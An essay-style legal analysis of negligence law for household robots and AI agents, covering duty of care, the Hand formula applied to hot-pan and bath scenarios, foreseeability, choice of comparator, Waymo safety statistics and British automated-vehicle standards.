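A second exception covers special relationships, which usually involve dependence. Schools owe care to students, for example, and innkeepers to guests. No established category links a manufacturer with its customer's toddler. The case is harder for a remote operator who sees the pan through the robot's camera, because the operator is a stranger to the child, but the family let the operator into the kitchen and may be depending on them. A court could reasonably extend the exception to cover the operator.

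Control of premises is a third route. People who control a building must take some care of those they let in, and in England, under the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, they must expect children to be less careful than adults. In most homes this duty falls on the owner or tenant. A landlord or care home that runs the locks and heating through a household agent cannot pass the duty to the software. A manufacturer that controls the agent through remote updates has little control over the home.

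On the facts of the pan case alone, an American or English court would probably find that the manufacturer owed the toddler no duty. That could change with evidence that the manufacturer had advertised the robot as keeping watch over the kitchen, or that the robot had opened the safety gate.

### Emergencies and machines that do not panic

The law makes some allowance for people whose actions in a sudden emergency look foolish afterwards. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Bedor v. Johnson* (2013) describes the sudden-emergency doctrine, under which a person facing unexpected circumstances that call for immediate attention need not show the judgment of someone acting under normal conditions. The doctrine doesn't apply if the person created the emergency.

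The Colorado Supreme Court then abolished the sudden emergency doctrine. Johnson had hit a patch of ice near Telluride and slid into Bedor's car. He drove that road regularly and knew there might be ice. The trial judge instructed the jury on sudden emergencies, and the jury found that Johnson had not been negligent. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, reasoning that "reasonable care under the circumstances" already covers emergencies and that a separate instruction might mislead jurors into applying a lower standard or ignoring how the driver came to be in the emergency. Arkansas, Mississippi, Nebraska and New Mexico had already dropped the instruction. LegalMatch's *Defenses to Tort Liability*, a guide for the public, says that most states still recognise the defence.

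Whether the sudden emergency doctrine should apply to a robot depends on why the law makes this allowance. *The Sudden Emergency Doctrine in Florida* discusses an 1874 New York case in which a woman jumped out of the way of a horse and wagon and hit her head on a building. The court excused her because she had jumped by instinct and had no time to look around. A model may also behave strangely in an unfamiliar situation, which can look like panic. But the law forgives panic because people cannot redesign themselves, and that reason does not cover a machine, which can be redesigned.

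Lack of time is a better excuse, since a robot arm takes time to stop and software takes time to process an image, but the manufacturer knows about those delays in advance. Its engineers had months to decide what the robot should do when a toddler runs into the kitchen. Their position is much like that of Johnson, who knew about the ice. The doctrine makes more sense for a human remote operator, who may have half a second to react.

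Even without the doctrine, a court has to consider physical limits. If a child pulls a pan off the stove while the robot is three metres away, perhaps no design choice could have prevented the burn. A jury can account for this by finding that the robot behaved reasonably in the circumstances, or that better behaviour would have made no difference.

### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to say how much care a duty of care requires comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke away from a Manhattan pier after men from a tugboat had adjusted its ropes. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, who was responsible for looking after it, had gone ashore 21 hours before the accident.

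In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. A bargee on board would have gone below, examined the damage and called for help, which are several of the steps expected of a household agent. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident, P, the size of the resulting loss, L, and the burden of adequate precautions, B. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

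$$B < P \times L$$

The court held that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours. The owner could recover the whole cost of the hole from the other companies, but only two thirds of the cost of the sinking.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He counted the bargee's loss of freedom as part of the burden, writing that the barge must not become "the bargee's prison". A robot doesn't need time off, so constant watching doesn't impose that burden, but the family's loss of privacy may replace it.

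**The pan.** Assume for now that the manufacturer has a duty. The figures here are all assumptions. A spoken warning costs the owner $0.50 in lost attention and prevents 80% of the injuries that would otherwise happen. The average loss from a burn is $40,000. The warning is worth giving when $0.50 is less than 80% of P times $40,000, or

$$P > \frac{0.50}{0.8 \times 40{,}000} = \frac{1}{64{,}000}$$

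An owner who left hot oil unattended once a day would take about 175 years to do it 64,000 times. Even a 1-in-64,000 chance of injury justifies a warning, so it seems the robot should speak up about every unattended pan.

However, a household hears more than one warning. Suppose the owner leaves a hot pan 200 times a year, with an average burn risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. The expected loss is then $200 a year. Suppose also that a child is nearby on only 20 of those occasions, and that those 20 account for 90% of the risk.

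| What the robot does | Warnings a year | Cost of attention | Injury cost prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about every unattended hot pan | 200 | $100 | $160 | $60 |
| Does the same, with 300 false alarms about cold pans | 500 | $250 | $160 | −$90 |
| Warns only when a child is nearby | 20 | $10 | $144 | $134 |
| Gives warnings that the owner has muted | 0 heard | $0 | $0 | $0 |

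Warning about every pan passes the test overall, but most of the individual warnings fail it. When no child is near, the chance of a burn is 1 in 360,000, far below the threshold. The 180 warnings given in that situation cost $90 and prevent $16 of harm.

The false alarms do more damage than the table shows. An owner who hears 500 warnings a year, only 20 of them important, will probably mute them all. If the same setting silences warnings about smoke or a gas leak, the loss is larger. A manufacturer therefore can't show reasonable care just by making the robot warn about everything. It has to make the robot good at telling a dangerous pan from a harmless one. It should also expect some owners to mute warnings and could, for example, let them silence routine reminders but not the warning about a child beside hot oil.

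The formula gives a clearer answer for the bath. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission has published rough estimates of how long hot water takes to give most adults third-degree burns, which destroy the full thickness of the skin.

| Water temperature | Time to a third-degree burn |
|---|---|
| 66°C (150°F) | 2 seconds |
| 60°C (140°F) | 6 seconds |
| 54°C (130°F) | 30 seconds |
| 49°C (120°F) | 5 minutes |

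Many water heaters store water at about 60°C, so an agent that fills a bath from the hot tap alone could severely scald a frail person in a few seconds. Older people are at greater risk because they often have thinner skin and take longer to get out.

A valve that limits water temperature might cost $100 to buy and fit, last for 3,000 baths and prevent 90% of serious scalds. If the average serious scald costs $200,000, the valve is worth fitting when the chance of a serious scald without it exceeds 1 in 1,800 over the valve's life, or about 1 in 5.4 million per bath. Even a robot that would seriously scald someone once in a million baths should therefore have one.

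A software limit would be cheaper than a mechanical valve, but it fails if the agent's sensor is badly calibrated, and the valve works without the sensor. The valve also needs no attention from the owner, so nobody has a reason to disable it. It rarely stops people from having the bath they want, since most find 40°C warm enough. England's building rules already limit the water supplied to baths in new homes to 48°C, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive advises a maximum of 44°C for vulnerable people. An agent that runs baths for older residents should have the 44°C limit.

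### Objections to pricing injury

Many people dislike this arithmetic. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) summarises law professor Gregory Keating's argument that physical injury is special because it takes away a person's ability to act. Keating thinks tort law should prevent physical harm as far as reasonably possible and put avoiding harm ahead of providing benefits. On this view, a child's burn should not be weighed on the same scale as a few hundred moments of annoyance.

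In the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball had hit a woman outside the ground. The club won because the chance of hitting anyone was tiny. Lord Reid thought it wrong to consider how difficult precautions would be, and said that if cricket creates a substantial risk at a ground, people should not play it there. In the *Wagon Mound (No 2)* appeal of 1966, he accepted that a reasonable person may weigh a small risk against the difficulty of removing it.

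It also matters that the manufacturer saves $100 by leaving out the valve, while the resident suffers the burn. A calculation based on lost earnings would put a low value on injuries to retired people, who are among those most likely to need help with a bath. It would be perverse to give them less protection because they no longer earn a wage.

The manufacturer may also choose the figures. If it estimates that warnings prevent 20% of burns instead of 80%, the threshold rises from 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 16,000, and nobody outside the company may be able to check the estimate. Juries seldom have to do these calculations. Judges usually tell them to consider how likely and how serious the harm was and what precautions were available, then let them weigh these factors.

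The formula is still useful for comparing precautions because it shows why a selective warning is better than a constant one. It is much less convincing as an excuse for omitting a cheap precaution against a terrible injury, especially when the company making the excuse supplied the numbers.

### What the manufacturer must foresee

P is a probability that somebody could have estimated beforehand. Manufacturers will often say that nobody could have predicted what their agent did, and they will often be right about the exact error. Abungu imagines an agent that controls a home's appliances and turns on the stove while the resident is asleep, setting fire to something nearby. The injured resident would describe this as a fire started by software with control of a stove, a risk anyone could foresee, while the company would describe the precise, unpredictable chain of events inside the model.

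Courts mostly prefer the general description, as Choi also argues. To find breach, an American jury usually needs to decide only that the conduct created a foreseeable risk of harm. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed others to the same dangers. After finding breach, the jury considers proximate cause, which includes whether the injury was of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk.

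English courts take a similar approach. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an unforeseeable explosion that burned him badly. He won because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a lid fell into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted over a worker a minute or two later. He lost because the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a foreseeable splash. The outcome can therefore depend on how broadly a court describes the "kind" of harm, which is not always easy to predict.

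For a household agent, the broad description should usually apply. MacKenzie (2025), a retired judge, argues in the commentary *AI Tort Liability* that developers can be negligent for releasing a system whose behaviour was "reasonably foreseeable, even if not perfectly predictable".

Abungu worries more about the duty stage, which comes first and which a judge decides. Some American states, such as Oregon, effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable. Iowa and Nebraska also start from a presumption, but policy reasons can defeat it. In states such as New York, judges look closely at the facts of each case and may dismiss a claim before a jury hears it because the particular failure was too strange.

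Abungu would leave the first group alone and let the second deny a duty only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to national security. The third group would change the most. Its judges would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it was caused by the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent the defendant developed. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. The injured person would still have to prove breach and proximate cause. The proposal covers only agents that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human oversight, and it excludes purely financial losses.

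Abungu's justification is that developers choose unpredictability. They could build simpler models that people can understand, but they build opaque ones because those perform better, so they should not be able to use the opacity as a defence. This is only partly convincing for household robots. Although a simple decision tree can control a thermostat, nobody knows how to make one fold laundry in a cluttered bedroom, so the manufacturer's choice is often between selling an opaque robot and selling none.

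The main objection is that the proposal drifts towards strict liability. If choosing an opaque model makes the developer responsible, every developer of a capable agent is responsible from the day the agent goes on sale, however carefully it was tested. Abungu discusses a related point that Dilan Esper and Keating made about negligence law in general. They argued that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries is unreasonably burdensome, and unlikely to make anyone more careful, because people can't guard against what they can't anticipate.

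Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that the law aims to help injured people as well as encourage precautions. The reply works for the proposal as written, since a developer that took reasonable care would still win at the breach stage. But Abungu accepts that the argument about opacity has implications for proximate cause too. If courts also applied it to breach, treating the building of an unpredictable agent as careless in itself, the result would be almost the same as strict liability. Courts that adopt the proposal should therefore limit the argument to the duty stage.

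The proposal would help the resident in the bath case if a New York judge thought the agent's error too peculiar to foresee. It would help the toddler less, because the robot fetched the laundry without malfunctioning. The toddler's lawyer would have to argue that ignoring a child beside hot oil was misalignment, since no family wants a robot to do that. Even if the judge agreed, the manufacturer could still say it was only a bystander.

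## Whom the agent should be compared with

Suppose the agent in the bath case filled the tub to 46°C. An ordinary adult who tested the water by hand might find it hot but pleasant. A trained carer who knew the 44°C limit for vulnerable people would add cold water, and another company's agent might never go above 40°C. The comparator is the person, machine or group a jury compares the agent with. Here, the choice of comparator determines whether the agent fell short and so whether the resident has good evidence against the manufacturer.

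### An ordinary careful adult

The simplest choice is the comparator courts already use, the reasonable person. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that AI is entering areas where human behaviour has set the norm, so the standard American law uses to judge that behaviour is a useful guide for AI too. The argument suits housework well because jurors have run baths and fried food themselves, and they don't need an expert to tell them that a careful adult keeps toddlers away from hot oil.

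Household agents are hard to compare with people because their skills are uneven. A robot with an infrared camera can see how hot a pan is from across the room, which no person can do. Almost any adult can tell when a toddler staring at a pan handle is about to grab it, but the same robot may not be able to. Diamantis objects that comparing AI only with humans sets too low a standard, since AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. This objection is right about measuring temperature, but the human standard for reading a toddler's intentions may still be too high for any agent on sale.

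### Children, disability and superior knowledge

Courts have long dealt with people whose abilities differ from the average, and their adjustments give some guidance.

American courts make allowance for a child's age, but not when the child takes up a dangerous adult activity. In *Dellwo v Pearson* (1961), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied the adult standard to a 12-year-old driving a motorboat, partly because other people on the water cannot know that a child is at the controls. Adult beginners get no allowance either. An essay in Lawfare explains that the same objective standard applies to racing drivers and new teenage drivers. Running a bath for a frail person is adult work, so a company should not get an allowance for a new agent by saying that it is still learning or by calling it a test version.

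Courts allow for disabilities such as blindness, but they may still expect a blind pedestrian to use a cane. *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) cites *Roberts v Ring*, a 1919 Minnesota case in which a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing ran over a seven-year-old boy. The driver was liable because a reasonable driver could have stopped in time. The court thought that someone with such infirmities "should refrain from operating an automobile".

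A manufacturer chooses a robot's sensors and which jobs to advertise it for, whereas people don't choose to have poor eyesight. An agent that cannot see the stove might deserve some allowance if the manufacturer kept it out of the kitchen or plainly told the family about the limitation, but it deserves none if the manufacturer sold it as a cook.

**Superior knowledge.** Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a jury takes account of skills or knowledge that exceed most people's. A driver who knows that a junction floods after rain must use that knowledge, even though a driver new to the road would not be careless for not knowing it.

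An agent that sees in infrared should therefore act on what its camera shows. If the burner is off and the oil looks harmless, a person walking past might reasonably ignore the pan, but an agent that measures the oil at 190°C has less excuse for ignoring it. The agent's poor understanding of toddlers should not lower the standard. Just as a blind person takes the precaution of using a cane, the agent should take the precaution of treating any toddler within reach of a hot pan as about to touch it.

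The standard of care rises with an agent's strengths but seldom falls because of its weaknesses. That would be harsh on a person, but it is fair for a product whose manufacturer decides what it can do and where it works. However, this rule gives manufacturers a reason to leave out sensors such as an infrared camera. A court can respond by considering whether it was careless to omit a cheap and useful sensor.

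### A trained carer or nanny

People who offer a skilled service have to show the skill of that trade. But in the English case *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a householder had fitted a door handle himself, and it came off in a visitor's hand. The visitor fell and was hurt. The Court of Appeal compared the householder with a reasonably competent amateur carpenter, not a professional working under a contract, and the visitor lost.

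On this approach, the comparator for a household agent would depend on what the manufacturer sold it as. A laundry robot that occasionally runs a bath resembles a householder doing a small repair himself. A robot advertised to families as a carer for older people should know what a trained carer knows, including the 44°C limit for bath water.

However, carers and nannies are a less clearly defined group than surgeons. One nanny may have a diploma in child development, while another may be a neighbour's teenage daughter. Lawyers would argue about which of them the agent should be compared with, and each side would find an expert to support its choice.

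The choice of comparator can also assume a duty that nobody accepted. In the pan case, a nanny would have dealt with the oil, because parents hire a nanny to watch their child, but nobody had given the laundry robot that job. Comparing the robot with a nanny assumes that it had a duty to protect the toddler, which is the point in dispute.

### Abbott's reasonable computer

Abbott would judge machines by the human standard in some cases and humans by the machine standard in others. Abbott first objects that a person who causes an accident usually pays only if they were careless, while the supplier of a computer that causes the same accident is likely to face strict liability. If the computer is safer than the person, the extra cost discourages people from using it, and more people get hurt.

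Abbott therefore proposes judging a machine under negligence if it is doing a task that a person could reasonably do and its supplier proves that it is safer than a person on average. The court would then judge what the machine did as if a person had done it, regardless of how carefully anyone had designed it. The software driving a taxi could qualify, but the engine could not, because a person can't do an engine's job. In a home, the rule could cover a model that decides how hot to run a bath, but not a cracked hose in the robot's arm.

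The supplier would lose this treatment if the evidence changed. In Abbott's example, Tesla predicts one death for every 200 million miles, but injured people prove that the real figure is one for every 50 million. Tesla would then face strict liability again. Abbott considers accepting a company's honest belief that its machine is safe, but rejects this because it would put "foxes in charge of guarding henhouses".

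Abbott's second, more radical proposal is to judge people by what a machine would have done, once the machine is safer than people and practical to use. For example, a driver doing 40 miles per hour on a dry road hits a child who runs out 150 feet ahead. If the same car under automated control would have stopped in about 100 feet, the driver would be liable, even though a reasonable human might have done no better.

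Abbott sees this as an extension of *Vaughan v Menlove*, the haystack case, in which it was no defence that Menlove had done his best. Compared with a good enough machine, everyone's best would fall short in the same way. People could still drive, but they would be liable for nearly every accident they caused.

A court would not compare the defendant with a machine if no such machine existed at the time, if the defendant could not get one, if it was prohibitively expensive, or if there was an overriding reason not to automate, such as a regulation requiring a human. A NEO costs $20,000, so the price exception would protect most families today.

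Abbott would compare a person with the machine at the moment of the accident, rather than ask whether a reasonable person would have used the safer machine. Abbott's example is a self-driving car that is ten times safer than a human in general but only half as safe on ice. A woman driving carefully hits black ice and crashes. If the test is whether she should have used the generally safer machine, she is liable for driving at all, even though the machine would probably have crashed too.

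Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024) argues that better statistics alone are not enough to create new duties, and that a duty to follow an AI's output depends on whether users can find out afterwards how the AI reached it. That information must also be easy to use, because otherwise checking could be too burdensome for the law to require anyone to rely on the AI.

The second proposal also fits family life badly. A careless driver's victims are mostly strangers, who benefit from an easier claim, but a careless cook's victim is often the cook's own child. If a jury compares a mother with a robot that never gets distracted, it may assign her more of the fault, and under several liability her burned child would collect less from everyone else. Parents also have reasons unrelated to accident rates for bathing their children themselves. Abbott allows for this by letting people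 keep their freedom and pay for the accidents, but that is a weak answer when the money comes from the injured person's own household.

The first proposal is more promising, but no maker of humanoid robots could use it yet. It requires proof that the agent is safer than a person, and household agents have not done enough work for anyone to prove this.

### The best agent and the average agent

If machines become the standard, a court still has to choose which machines. Abbott mentions the customary, the average and the safest technology. For example, if a self-driving Audi hit a child, a jury could compare its stopping time with those of self-driving Volvos.

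Comparing every agent with the safest one would push companies to catch up. But all the others would fall below the standard on the day a better one appeared, even if the new one cost five times as much. There may also be no single best agent, since the one that is safest near a stove could be the worst at carrying things downstairs. The law requires reasonable care, which is less than the best care anyone can provide. A rival's safer agent is still useful evidence that a precaution was possible.

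The average agent is an easier standard, but it could excuse failings that a whole industry shares. If every robot on sale ignored toddlers, a robot that ignored a toddler would meet the standard. The average is also close to meaningless when there are few agents to compare. Several manufacturers may build on the same model, and a court would then largely be comparing that model with itself.

### Diamantis's hybrid test

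Diamantis avoids the shortage of machines by adding people to the comparison. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes the definition: an AI is reasonable if it causes less harm than "the weighted average of harm" that everyone doing the task causes, human and AI together. The benchmark is

$$\text{benchmark} = \frac{\text{human injuries} + \text{AI injuries}}{\text{human activity} + \text{AI activity}}$$

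Here, "injuries" means injuries that the person or agent caused. These invented figures for a year of home cooking show how the test works.

| Who cooks | Sessions | Injuries | Injuries per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 90 million | 450 | 5.00 |
| Agent A | 8 million | 24 | 3.00 |
| Agent B | 2 million | 12 | 6.00 |
| Everyone | 100 million | 486 | 4.86 |

Agent A passes because 3 is below 4.86, and agent B fails. In *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, an interview in Corporate Crime Reporter, Diamantis explains that a company pays for all the accidents its AI causes if the AI does worse than the benchmark, and for none if it does better. A's manufacturer would therefore pay for none of its 24 injuries, while B's would pay for all 12. The rule is meant to give companies a reason to release only agents that make an activity safer overall.

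The benchmark falls as good agents spread. In the next table, agent A takes over work from humans, while the total stays at 100 million sessions and no one's injury rate changes.

| Human sessions | Agent A | Agent B | Benchmark per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 8 million | 2 million | 4.86 |
| 50 million | 48 million | 2 million | 4.06 |
| 10 million | 88 million | 2 million | 3.26 |

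A small newcomer that injures people at a rate of 4 per million would pass comfortably in the first row, barely pass in the second and fail in the third.

The benchmark does not always tighten. If B had taken over 40 million of the human sessions instead, it would have risen to 5.26. And once A does almost all the cooking, the benchmark is practically A's own rate. A could then injure three people per million sessions indefinitely and still meet the benchmark, even if doing better would cost little.

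Liability is also all or nothing. If B had caused nine injuries, its rate would have been 4.5 and it would have passed. A tenth injury would have raised the rate to 5, above the benchmark, and B's manufacturer would have had to pay for all ten.

The most serious weakness is that the human figures include careless people, and negligence law has never accepted an average that includes them as the standard of care. Suppose distracted or drunk cooks account for 30 million of the 90 million human sessions and 300 of the 450 injuries. Careful cooks would then cause 150 injuries in 60 million sessions, or 2.5 per million. Agent A, at 3 per million, would comfortably beat the benchmark but be more dangerous than a careful cook.

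### Too few injuries to count

Injuries are rare, so chance has a large effect on these rates. An agent exactly as safe as the benchmark would average 9.7 injuries in 2 million sessions, but it would have 12 or more about 27% of the time, so B might have failed through bad luck.

A new agent has the opposite problem. Suppose it has cooked 200,000 times without hurting anyone. If its true injury rate per session is *r*, the probability of *n* sessions without an injury is roughly $e^{-rn}$. Setting that probability at 5% gives the highest rate that the clean record leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

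$$r \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{200{,}000} = 15 \text{ per million}$$

The perfect record therefore rules out only rates above about 15 per million, roughly three times the benchmark. Showing that the agent has a rate below the benchmark of 4.86 per million would take about 617,000 sessions without an injury. The planned batch of 100 Nori A3 robots, each cooking once a day, would need almost 17 years to complete that many.

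The software would not stay the same for 17 years. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the robotaxi technology on the road today may differ from the technology that drove many of the recorded miles. Every large update to a household agent raises the same doubt about its earlier record.

### Driving, where people have counted

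Diamantis tells Corporate Crime Reporter that states already collect much of the data the hybrid test needs. That is largely true for driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It says its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse.

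Independent evidence supports a large advantage for Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places and years. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, Smart Cities Dive gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Results for individual cities are less reliable, because each city accounts for only part of the 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than humans' in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

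These comparisons use the whole population of drivers. Waymo has also modelled a fully attentive driver. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), she came out from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her. Waymo's model predicts that a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour, with more than five times the energy. She reported minor injuries.

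A fully attentive driver is a demanding comparator, since few real drivers are fully attentive all the time. But the comparison begins only when the child appears. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, argues in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off beforehand or taken another route. He notes that young drivers have much worse safety records than old ones despite their faster reflexes.

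The scene partly supports his argument. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (2026) recorded other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the speed limit at the crash site was 25 miles per hour, but that a 15-mile-per-hour zone ended only about 40 feet before it. That report is preliminary, and the board has not yet determined the cause.

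A fair comparison between a household robot and a careful person has to start early enough to include the precautions the person would have taken before the emergency. A robot might catch a falling pan faster than any human could and still compare badly with someone who would have turned the handle towards the wall ten minutes earlier.

### "Careful and competent"

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles so that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes setting the standard at exactly that level. A draft United Nations regulation uses almost the same words.

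The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had considered three standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

The government sets "careful and competent" above the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted, and skilled drivers who are not always careful. Under its draft principles, any human data used for comparison should come from similar places and include enough drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey traffic rules. This avoids the hybrid test's main weakness.

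The draft also describes how a vehicle should behave instead of setting a target such as a certain percentage fewer collisions. The vehicle should control itself well, anticipate hazards, follow traffic rules, interact safely with other people and adapt to road conditions. The government rejected a numerical target because British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results soon, some police forces' collision records are unreliable, and accident counts arrive too late to help decide whether a new vehicle may go on the road.

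Examiners can assess behaviour before anyone is hurt. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' framework to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering an even stricter standard, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for examiners.

### What homes lack

People don't have to pass a test to do household tasks such as running a bath, so there is no examiners' framework to adapt for household agents. Household work also has no common unit of activity. Miles driven can be counted for both human drivers and robotaxis, but a "cooking session" could mean warming soup or deep-frying chicken. If families have the robot warm the soup and do the frying themselves, the robot will look safer than it is. Counting hours of operation would be no better, since an hour of folding towels carries almost no risk of a burn.

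Household accidents are also poorly recorded. Police reports cover many road crashes, but a father who burns his thumb on a pan doesn't report it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission has long estimated injuries involving household products from a sample of hospital emergency departments. This gives a rough count of the more serious injuries, but not of the times people used a stove safely.

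A household agent could have the opposite problem if its interaction log records every splash. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS figures, dealt with a similar imbalance, because companies report even tiny bumps involving automated cars. It used the description of each incident to classify whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the incidents were reportable or possibly reportable. Counting every incident would have made the automated cars look more than four times as dangerous as counting only those. Researchers could sort household logs in the same way, but they would need human records to compare them with.

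Omissions are even harder to count. In the pan case, the owner was cooking, and the robot walked past the pan while fetching laundry, just before the toddler was burned. A statistician would probably record the burn as an injury caused by a human cook, which would raise the benchmark slightly and make household agents look better.

### A good record and a bad mistake

Suppose agent A sets a pan of hot oil on the floor beside a crawling baby. No careful adult would do that. If the baby is burned, the family gets no compensation under the hybrid test, because A causes fewer injuries overall than the benchmark. When Corporate Crime Reporter asked whether a self-driving car that malfunctioned and killed someone would escape liability in this way, Diamantis said yes.

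A good safety record does not excuse a person's negligence in court. A surgeon who has operated safely for 20 years must still pay damages after carelessly leaving a sponge inside a patient. American courts generally don't let a driver use a good driving record to prove that they drove carefully on the day of a crash.

Regulators can be just as unwilling to judge by an average alone. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua reports that three cars had driven into an active construction closure and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, so nobody had a negligence claim. But the cars had kept entering construction zones even after similar incidents in May led to corrective measures.

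Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, would give the averages more weight. He told Smart Cities Dive in a statement that people should judge these technologies on data from millions of miles and not overreact to "a single viral video" or an isolated incident. His argument is persuasive when a government is deciding whether to allow the machines at all, but it is a poor reason to refuse compensation to somebody a machine has injured.

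Diamantis's own reply concerns incentives. Human cooks would have caused 40 injuries in agent A's 8 million sessions, and A caused 24. If A's manufacturer withdrew it for fear of lawsuits, 16 more people a year would be hurt. But paying for the worst mistakes need not make the manufacturer withdraw A. Suppose a careful person would have avoided 6 of the 24 injuries, and the manufacturer pays $40,000 for each of those 6. It would pay $240,000 in total, or three cents per cooking session.

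Machine errors may also seem worse than they are because they are strange. Every juror recognises the mistake of a cook who forgets a pan while answering the phone, but a robot putting the pan on the floor seems bizarre. Jurors should try to judge a mistake by how dangerous it was and how easily the agent could have avoided it, though putting the pan on the floor is indefensible even by that test.

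The better approach is to compare the particular act with what a careful adult, or a trained carer if the manufacturer sold the agent as one, would have done with the agent's senses. The agent's overall record should instead count as evidence of whether the manufacturer was careful in deciding to sell the agent and keep it on sale. Even then, the record needs to be broken down by who was hurt, because an agent that halved burns among adults and doubled them among toddlers could have a very good average. One of the British draft principles for self-driving vehicles is similar: they should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users.

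## Writing and testing a definition of reasonable conduct

After a pan burns a toddler, a jury can ask what a careful adult would have done in that kitchen. The jurors know where the pan stood, how close the child was and what happened next. The robot's engineers had to decide months earlier how it would behave in kitchens they had never seen. Rane accepts that nobody could list every reasonable action for every situation in advance.

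Courts have also resisted putting numbers on the word "reasonable". In *McCullough v State* (1983), a criminal case Rane describes, a Nevada judge told jurors that proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" meant about seven and a half on a scale of zero to ten. The state's supreme court reversed because it considered the concept "inherently qualitative" and thought numbers would probably confuse people.

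Engineers still need a definition a machine can follow, and they may choose whichever reading of "reasonable" is easiest to code. *The Reasonableness Machine* (Sheppard, 2021) considers what would happen if a computer took over the jury's decision about breach. Scholars have read the reasonable person test as average conduct, as the Hand formula, as a community's conventions and as a moral judgment. Sheppard expects supporters of automation to be drawn to average conduct, a fringe reading, because it costs less to build. Better technology may later lower the cost of automating the mainstream readings, but ordinary people would still lose their say as jurors. Robot manufacturers face the same temptation because "as safe as average" is a simple target, although a jury can still judge the robot's conduct afterwards.

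A manufacturer can specify careful behaviour with fixed rules, with written principles, by training a model on people's judgments, or by building in features such as a confirmation step. Most manufacturers will probably combine these methods. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on Google's robot models, describes several layers of protection, including a model that reasons about safety before the robot moves and low-level systems that avoid collisions.

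### Fixed rules

A fixed rule works best when the danger depends on one quantity that a sensor can measure. For example, "Never fill a bath above 44°C" applies however badly the model misreads a request for a "nice and toasty" bath. The agent still needs some judgment below that limit, because a baby's bath should be several degrees cooler.

A rule for the hot pan is harder to write. Suppose the rule is "never leave a hot pan unattended when a child is near". The robot has to decide whether the pan is hot, whether an adult in the next room is attending to it, and how close counts as near. An engineer could replace the vague words with numbers, say a pan above 60°C and a child within two metres. But a toddler can cross two metres in a few seconds, and the same rule would set off an alarm for a child strapped into a high chair.

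Rules can also conflict. For example, a robot that must always stay a metre away from children cannot close a safety gate while a toddler is leaning on it.

### Written principles

In 2009 roboticists said they could not build Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics into a machine because the laws are in English. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) point out that this is no longer true, because an engineer can now put rules in plain English at the start of a model's prompt. They call such a set of rules a constitution.

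Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human or, through inaction, letting one come to harm. This is much stricter than negligence law, which would probably impose no duty in the pan case. It also fails in ordinary situations, since a robot surgeon that may not injure anyone could not operate. The researchers therefore had a model repeatedly look for situations where a rule fails and amend the rule to cover them. For the First Law, this produced a weaker duty to minimise harm.

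Most of their rules came from pictures of ordinary scenes in homes and offices. One model suggested a dangerous change to a scene, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and another model drew it. The first model then wrote safe and unsafe instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the unsafe ones. The team combined the rules into constitutions that ranged from 18 general rules to a document of 306 lines.

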